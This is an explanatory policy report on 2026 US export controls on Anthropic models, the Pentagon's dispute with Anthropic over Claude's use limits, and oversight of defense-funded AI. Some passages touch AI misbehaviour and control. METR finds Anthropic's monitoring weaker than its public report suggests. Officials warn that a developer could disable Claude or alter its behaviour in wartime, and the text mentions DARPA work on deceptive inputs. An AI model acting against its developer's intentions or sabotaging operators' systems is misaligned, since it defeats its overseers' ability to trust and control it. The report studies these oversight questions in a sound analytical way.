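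Anthropic's Dario Amodei and officials including the commerce and treasury secretaries then held a day of tense calls, according to Politico reporting recounted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Commerce's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world could have either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

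HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Both were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that less capable models could do similar things. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its evidence, and the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

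On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Commerce sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 was still blocked. On June 30, Anthropic said Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and announced it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

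The controls lasted 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging a model's security risks and of remedies proportionate to those risks. This criticism seems fair even if the danger was real, because the order also took the models away from people using them to defend computers.

### Is using a model an export?

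Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a license. BIS has sent many of these to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the tool normal, but it considers the breadth of this order unprecedented.

The letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the second power concerns listed countries, so it is a strange basis for excluding a Canadian lawyer or a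 British hospital.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

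Commerce's best reply is that selling a model's answers comes close to exporting the model if enough answers can reproduce it. In a process called distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this.

Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because BIS does not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished copy of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be easier than recovering source code, but it suggests that a theoretical risk of copying isn't enough to create a deemed export.

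Rozenshtein, who thinks the government's authority was at least plausible, has suggested a different theory, under which a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build a restricted missile part might qualify, but a summary of a court case would not. This theory supports a much narrower order than the one Commerce issued, because the June letter named the two models rather than any particular kind of answer.

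Observers also disagree about the motive. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials more likely had a safety concern and used the only legal tool they had, which happened to apply to foreigners. The global shutdown fits that explanation, because a government targeting Europeans would not have wanted to cut off Americans as well.

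The episode is strong evidence that private funding does not exempt a model from export controls. Commerce acted because of the models' reported abilities, and its letter did not depend on any Pentagon contract. A defense-funded model with the same abilities would have been just as exposed to controls.

### What changed afterward

The government moved toward reviewing models before release. On June 26, the day of the second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

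In November, BIS issued an interim rule that removes the unused classification for model weights and restricts remote use of advanced American chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a license to supply these chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses to send the chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

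The threshold for remote use is a total processing performance (a BIS measure of computing capacity) of 12 million, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A medium-sized public computing center could reach it. If Henningsmoen's Canadian centers used American chips and sold that much capacity to a Chinese-owned company, the rule could apply to them even if a civilian ministry had paid for everything.

BIS attached this control to physical chips, which it clearly has the power to regulate. The rule therefore does little to settle whether asking a model a question is an export, and BIS could make the June argument again.

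### Satellites: fifteen years on the munitions list

The Commerce Department could end its order against Anthropic with a letter. Munitions status is usually harder to remove, and commercial satellites are the best-known example of the harm it can cause.

In the mid-1990s, the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to commercial export rules. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Satellite-industry engineers helped investigate, and critics in Congress said their advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress passed a law that put all satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999. The law took away the president's power to remove them, so reform had to wait until Congress amended the law in January 2013. New rules returned most commercial satellites to Commerce Department control in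 2014, though exports to China remained banned.

During those years, an ordinary television satellite was legally a munition. An American manufacturer could need approval before it discussed technical details with a French customer or a British insurer. The European competitor now called Thales Alenia Space responded by advertising satellites that it said contained no parts from the American munitions list, and China launched some of them on its own rockets.

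How much business American companies lost is disputed. Critics of the controls often said that the American share of the market fell from 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. Another common estimate is a fall from 83% before 1999 to 50% by 2008. These estimates can't both describe the same market unless the American share doubled between 2005 and 2008. One probably covers exports and the other all commercial orders.

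The first comparison also starts four years before the controls returned, so it may include losses that came before them. Demand for new satellites dropped after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. American companies very likely lost some sales because of the controls. Customers said so, and competitors designed products to avoid the controls. But the market-share figures are too unclear to show how many sales were lost.

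Defense funding did not cause any of this, since private companies had paid for most of the satellites. The episode is evidence of the harm munitions status does once an item has it. That harm could be greater for AI, because a frontier model might lose much of its commercial value during a few months' wait for a license. A communications satellite may work for 15 years, so its buyer can tolerate that delay.

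### Encryption: a new list but old restrictions

Strong encryption software was also on the munitions list until 1996. To sell abroad without special permission, American companies usually weakened their products to use 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. This gave foreign customers good reason to buy other products. In August 1995, a French researcher used computers at academic institutions to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days.

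In November 1996, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's rules. The change at first helped less than its supporters had hoped, because companies could export somewhat stronger products, with 56-bit keys, only if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys. The government relaxed the rules more substantially in January 2000, when it let companies export most commercial products after a technical review.

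A developer that secures a dual-purpose statement from the Pentagon gets a different regulator, BIS, whose commercial rules are more flexible. BIS can still make those rules strict, so the change does not by itself make the technology easy to export.

Under Code of Federal Regulations (2018), published encryption software stays under the commercial export rules unless it meets certain conditions. This is a useful precedent for controlling open-weight models because it shows that BIS can write an exception to the exclusion for published material. Such an exception would be much less effective against weights that people had already copied.

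### European rules and work between allies

The EU's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, has a common list of controlled items, but national governments issue export licenses. They can also require a license for an unlisted item if, for instance, it might be used to help make weapons of mass destruction or go to the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo. A 2025 revision added quantum computers and some advanced chips to the list, but not general-purpose AI models.

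Defense funding matters less to an item's legal status in Europe. The EU's separate military list mostly covers items specially designed or modified for military use, and it has no equivalent of the American entries for developmental items funded by the Department of Defense. A civilian model would not become military equipment just because the Dutch defense ministry had paid for it.

The EU also has no general rule on deemed exports. Its controls apply mainly when software or technology leaves the EU, including by electronic transfer, so a researcher in Munich can usually show their work to an Indian colleague in the next office. But the EU's research exemption is narrower than the American one, which includes applied research. It covers only "basic scientific research" not mainly aimed at a practical goal. A European university training a model to detect tumors might therefore have to rely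 on publishing its results rather than the research exemption.

These differences affect any joint project between allies. If Americans contributed munitions-list technology, the European partners would need Washington's permission to pass on anything that contained it. Since 2024, approved organizations in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many munitions-list items without individual licenses, but most NATO members have no such arrangement. The European Defence Fund requires that countries outside the program have no control over the results of the development work it funds, so an American part with munitions status could make a project ineligible.

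Commercial status makes cooperation easier, but the June order showed that it does not make cooperation secure. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to both models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. CEPA reports that the order angered Europeans. The order also helped prompt Leicht's proposal for a frontier developer outside the US and China.

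Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access and the ability to run models on domestic computers, with open-weight models as a fallback. Shared computing centers like those Henningsmoen wants would help countries run models domestically and fall back on open-weight ones. A center in Ottawa that already had a copy of an open-weight model could keep running it after an order like June 12's, though it might struggle to buy more American chips.

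## What happens to safety research and safety rules

Export rules govern who may have a model, but its safety and permitted uses depend more on the developer's own practices, many of which are voluntary. Developers publish evaluations of their models and reports of incidents in which a model did harm, let outsiders test the models, and set use restrictions. They also tolerate employees who publicly criticize the company or its customers. A funder that finds one of these practices inconvenient can ask the developer to drop it.

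### What the companies allow now

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting against their developer's intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage and less because of safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

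METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. These examples made the company's monitoring look weaker, so someone who read only the public report would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

In October Anthropic also gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

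Both arrangements are new, and the companies chose to make them. The voluntary openness that defense money would replace already has gaps.

### What a defense contract could forbid or require

Publication is the easiest of these practices to restrict. If a developer took Pentagon money under the standard disclosure clause, its safety evaluations would be subject to prepublication review like any other document about the contract. Anthropic can make METR redact a passage, but a contracting officer could withhold the whole report. Officials would sometimes have good reason to do so, because a careful list of the ways a military model fails would also help an adversary attack it.

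Fewer outsiders might be able to test models, but testing could become more thorough. Testers would need security clearances to see how a model handles classified data, and a contract could exclude foreign testers. But the Pentagon also tests models itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud companies check a new Claude model's security and behavior before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The order is the most detailed public record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

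The 2025 development agreements entitled the Pentagon to risk forecasts for upcoming models. A ministry that funded a model could therefore learn more about its dangers than outside evaluators do now, while the public could learn less.

Secrecy rules make it hard to protect staff who dissent. An employee who leaks a company's secrets usually risks dismissal and a lawsuit. If the evidence of danger is classified, giving it to a reporter can be a crime.

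The Pentagon already opposes use restrictions that go beyond the law. In a January 9, 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. The heading of that section included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order covers procurement, but the department is unlikely to ask for less when it pays for a model's training.

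A project that is only defense-counted would escape all of these terms.

### Two limits on Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. The policy always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

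Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken its promise.

The department accepted these terms for a long time. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed the development agreement.

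The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spent three months exchanging drafts and fairly courteous emails.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated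 Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The government responded with four measures, although the last two had much the same purpose:

| Measure | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Ruled unlawful in California |
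| Hegseth's post on X, February 27 | Barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Designation under a law from 2010 | Shut Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems | Ruled unlawful in California |
| Designation under a law from 2018 | Kept Claude out of the department's supply chain | Upheld in Washington, with a request for rehearing pending |

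Hegseth's post went much further than the formal designations. It would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its email. Hegseth also announced the designation without waiting for the risk assessment that the Pentagon's regulations require.

### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth's case is about democratic control. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, within limits set by Congress and the courts, but they don't elect the head of a software company. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use of its product has a kind of veto over military operations. No commander would want to call a supplier during a missile attack, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit.

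Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But he objected to selling Claude for two uses. He thought it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and he argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

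The surveillance argument seems the stronger of the two. The Pentagon can test whether a model is reliable, and poor results would justify waiting for a better model rather than ruling out the use forever. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, especially when the department's own lawyers will usually be the first to interpret it.

Democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose its own supplier, a right Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker reason to stop a boot maker from using Claude.

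### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the designations rested on two different laws, according to its brief to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026). It won in one court and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law was also a poor fit, because Congress wrote it to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

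The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But Anthropic has no access to a model once the military is running it, and the government backed away from Michael's warning. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

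The government's dealings with Anthropic made this harder to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

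The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation barred contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported. In June the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request to reconsider, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

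The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had seen no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

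Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws. But the judges also disagreed about which model mattered. Lin considered the model the military was already running, which can't change by itself. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that the military would soon need a newer model, and that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

Katsas has a point. Training shapes what a model will refuse to do, and outside testers cannot yet rule out hidden tendencies, as METR's review of Anthropic suggests. But both are true of every developer. Anthropic differed in that it had announced its objections in advance, which a saboteur would be foolish to do. If the ruling stands, a developer that says publicly what its models should not do may be giving the Pentagon evidence against itself, and its competitors have a reason to say less.

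On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Unless the court grants the request, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

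### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He seems to have been roughly right. Google later accepted "all lawful use", while OpenAI said it kept discretion over its own safety settings.

In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his judgment deserves some skepticism. But discretion over safety settings is not the same as a ban on a particular use. OpenAI's engineers may decide how the model responds to a dangerous request, while the Pentagon still decides what the model is used for. The public wording doesn't settle whether OpenAI or the Pentagon would prevail if the model refused a lawful order.

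By September the Pentagon was moving its last classified work off Claude and had begun to use "military-tuned" frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Even if nobody restricts outside evaluators such as METR, they might test a model's public version very carefully and still learn little about how the military's version behaves.

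### When the ministry pays for the training

The Anthropic dispute was about procurement and a modest development agreement. Anthropic could refuse because investors had paid for its models. Its revenue doubled in the following quarter, but this is limited evidence that a company can refuse safely, because Lin's injunction stopped the government from enforcing the wider ban for that whole quarter. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted the company with doubts, and it feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

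A developer that needed a defense ministry to pay for its next training run would be much easier to pressure, and the ministry could do it by letting the agreement expire, without needing a blacklist.

Lin's ruling gives a developer little protection against that, because it leaves the Pentagon free to pick another supplier. American courts also give the government more leeway when it acts as a customer or employer than when it uses its powers over the public. If it ends a contract because of something the contractor said, a court balances the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its programs well. Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic, because they went far beyond ending a contract, and that they would have failed it anyway. A developer would find it harder to challenge a quiet decision not to renew its contract.

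The developer would also have a weaker moral claim to restrict how its model is used. A company that built a model with investors' money can reasonably decide which uses it will sell the model for. Hegseth's argument about elected government becomes much stronger if taxpayers paid for the training.

On the other hand, a ministry can come to depend on its developer. The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took until about October because several of its systems used the model, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC story. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying the change had no operational impact, but Palantir runs one of those systems and had reason to reassure its customer. A ministry that had put billions into a single developer would find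 leaving even harder and might tolerate a few limits.

The episode is discouraging for the conditional view. Anthropic's written limits lasted about two years before a change of policy at the top made them unacceptable. A legislature could give such limits more force by writing them into the funding law. The Pentagon's formula would then help protect them, since a use that Congress had banned would not be lawful.

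### Safety research that DARPA has paid for

A defense ministry that rejects a developer's limits may still want dependable systems, because soldiers need equipment that works under attack and does what they expect. DARPA has funded research on this for years.

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid about a dozen teams to build systems that could explain their output and to test whether the explanations helped users. Gunning and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, reported that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough that people needed help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. DARPA's researchers published these results and released a public software toolkit.

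Another program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. For instance, a printed pattern stuck to a wall can make software detect an object that isn't there. In 2021 GARD's researchers released Armory, a testbed for running the same attack against different defenses, along with more than 1,000 photographs of such patterns in real scenes. Like the speech recordings DARPA paid for in the 1980s, both let researchers compare their methods on equal terms.

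DARPA's Assured Autonomy program looked for ways to prove that a machine with learned components would stay within safe limits, and to warn its operator when it was about to exceed them. One test case was an aircraft that used a camera to steer itself along a taxiway.

Hospitals and carmakers need the same things, so this is good evidence that defense money can pay for safety research that others can use. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because most of the work involved smaller, more specialized systems than today's language models. Results may also be harder to publish as the research gets closer to real equipment. DARPA's SABER program, announced in 2025, is meant to create a team that attacks the military's own AI to find weaknesses, which the Pentagon has obvious reasons to keep secret.

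The programs also cover only part of what people mean by AI safety. They help a system do what its operator wants, while Anthropic's two limits concerned which uses an operator should be allowed. A defense ministry has little reason to fund research that might show it should stop some of its own uses of AI.

### Secret safety measures

Governments can make safety work secret without a defense contract. In August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that neither side had disclosed, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies suggested ways to keep receiving federal contracts.

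Some secrecy may be sensible, because a company that explains exactly how it detects hackers helps them avoid detection. But if outsiders don't know what a measure is, they can't judge whether it works or whether the company is following it. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring only because it had access to nonpublic material.

A company that hopes to keep its federal contracts also has a reason to cooperate on safety, which is useful, and a reason not to complain if the safety measures are poor. Both incentives would be stronger for a developer that relied on government funding.

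### Employees who object

In 2018 Google's staff showed that employees could change a company's defense work. Google was supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to identify objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Surveys from the following years suggest that the protesters spoke for only some of their profession. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 American AI professionals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and found that only about a quarter felt negatively about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers. Most opposed work on lethal autonomous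 weapons, but they objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics. So Anthropic kept a limit that many researchers would have chosen, though these surveys predate the war in Ukraine and today's models.

The companies have since changed more than the surveys would lead one to expect. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Bego writes that many commercial AI companies became willing to explore military work that year, and gives the Anthropic dispute as an example of the dangers of getting so close to a government. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the same dispute as a return to the tensions over Maven. The dispute is also directly connected to Maven, since Claude was sorting intelligence in Palantir's Maven system until the Pentagon removed it.

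Defense funding could make protests like the one at Google in 2018 less likely. Google's employees could object to Maven because they had found out about it. If a project were classified, most employees would not know enough about it to object, and those who did would have accepted the secrecy rules when they joined it.

Staff at the AI companies still object. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understood the technology. They were defending a developer's right to set limits, a smaller demand than asking their own employers to give up military work. Google signed its "all lawful use" agreement the following month.

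## Who oversees the work

Staff who object to a project can resign or sign a letter, but they cannot demand its accounts or cut its budget, as Congress can. In the United States, the choice between a civilian and a defense budget determines which lawmakers oversee the project and how much the public learns about it. The source of funding matters less in the European Union, where most of the rules depend on a project's legal purpose.

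### One project, two sets of overseers

Suppose the US government wants to spend $300 million on a language model for hospitals and research laboratories, and could give the money to either the NSF or the Pentagon. Either way, authorizing committees in Congress write the policy and appropriations committees provide the money.

| | Through the NSF | Through the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets policy | House Science and Senate Commerce committees, in laws that are years apart | House and Senate Armed Services committees, in a law every year |
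| Who provides the money | Appropriations subcommittees for commerce, justice and science | Appropriations subcommittees for defense |
| Who audits | The NSF's inspector general and GAO | The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO |
| Who tests the model | No dedicated office | Pentagon testers, if the military uses it |
| What the public can request | Most records, under the Freedom of Information Act | Records under the same act, with more grounds for refusal |
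| What officials may keep secret | Mainly company secrets and personal data | Also test results, contract details or a whole military version |

The annual defense law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 in early June 2026, after a 14-hour session, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee, which planned to work in closed session, approved a different version the following week by 18 votes to 9, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights*. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, so everything in the fiscal 2027 bills is a proposal.

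The NDAA mostly sets policy, so the project would still need an appropriation. According to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026), three of the four defense committees had finished their work by August. The fourth, the Senate Appropriations Committee, still had only a committee draft of its spending bill six weeks into the fiscal year (*Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

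Defense money can also bypass the yearly review. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon just over $150 billion through a single budget law outside the normal appropriations bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that almost a year later, the department had committed only half of it. For 2027 the administration again asked for large one-time sums, and the committee moved nearly $69 billion of that money into the annual bill, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. If one-time money paid for the hospital model, appropriators would not automatically review it the next year.

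### What Congress asks about military AI

Supporters of defense funding can fairly say that no civilian AI program gets this much attention from lawmakers. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act set up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI and a framework for assessing and overseeing models, according to LawAI. The committee's subjects include artificial general intelligence (DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025)). The act also gives Congress more insight into the department's legal analysis of autonomous weapons and requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of their AI, Lawfare reports.

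The fiscal 2027 bills would go further. The House text would create a program for reporting AI accidents and weaknesses across the Pentagon (House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Incidents would include any case in which a system caused unintended harm, exceeded its approved limits, or could foreseeably have done serious damage. After the most serious incidents, officials would have to write a plan to fix the problem and confirm that the fix was in place before using the system again. The department could not punish soldiers, civilian staff or contractors for reporting in good faith.

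An engineer at a subcontractor would therefore have a legal way to report a dangerous flaw to the Pentagon, even where secrecy rules made it a crime to tell a newspaper. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants GAO to examine how the department uses nondisclosure agreements and protects whistleblowers.

Committees sometimes push for civilian benefits too. The House committee asked for a briefing on a DARPA project to make blood that needs no refrigeration, including what was being done to commercialize it. It could ask for the same information about an AI model for hospitals.

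But defense committees mainly want to get working AI to the military quickly. The same House bill would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Officials would measure how long each step took and report their progress every year. Managers would have to explain to Congress why they missed the 30-day goal, but might never have to account for skimping on the security tests the bill also requires.

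The incident program would also cover only AI within the Defense Department. If the hospital model gave doctors bad advice, the program's staff might never hear of it, even though the Pentagon had paid for the training. The contract would need a separate reporting requirement.

Congress has trouble making the Defense Department comply with laws it has already passed. The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA both use travel limits to press for compliance, which lawmakers don't usually do with an agency that responds to their requests. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and notes that the Senate version limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The House bill would withhold part of the defense secretary's travel budget until the secretary certifies that the department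 has reported certain military orders to Congress (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*).

Oversight of the Pentagon's investments in companies is less developed. In June a Senate panel proposed an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on the department's ownership stakes, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). The Pentagon is already making such deals, so Congress would be setting rules after the fact. A developer that gave the Pentagon shares or warrants as part of a defense loan might have a part-owner with little oversight.

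### Inspectors and testers

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct. The defense secretary can stop an investigation to protect certain secrets, such as war plans, but must give Congress the reasons. The NSF's director has no comparable power over that agency's inspector general.

Inspectors general face political pressure at civilian agencies as well as at the Pentagon. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those of the Pentagon and several civilian departments, so moving an AI project to a civilian budget would not have protected its inspector general from dismissal.

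Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, which makes it harder for a program's managers to hide a bad result. Few civilian research agencies have a similar office. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, just as the military was preparing to use far more AI. The office also concentrates on major military programs and would probably not test a model meant for hospitals.

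### A ninth failed audit

On November 16, 2026, the Pentagon failed its annual financial audit for the ninth time in a row. It has failed every year since the first department-wide audit in 2018. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 the year before. Those 14 units hold 56% of the department's assets. The Pentagon has 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code.

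For fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found 26 material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in financial controls, and issued a "disclaimer of opinion" (DoW OIG (2026)). A failed audit of this kind means that the department could not supply enough reliable evidence for auditors to judge its accounts, not that the money has disappeared. A 1990 law makes each agency's inspector general responsible for the audit but allows them to hire outside firms to do it (Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026)). From fiscal 2027, an independent accounting firm will audit the Pentagon under the inspector general's supervision (DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*).

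Congress has ordered the Defense Department to pass a financial audit for fiscal 2028, and a House bill would create a task force to help. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, called passing "a time problem" and said AI lets auditors test more data. Some of that AI comes from xAI, which the department also pays to develop AI agents.

Financial auditors check whether an agency's accounts are accurate, not whether a model was worth buying. The NSF has passed its audits for more than two decades, but it could still fund a useless model. Opponents therefore make too much of the Defense Department's audit results when they cite them against a particular project.

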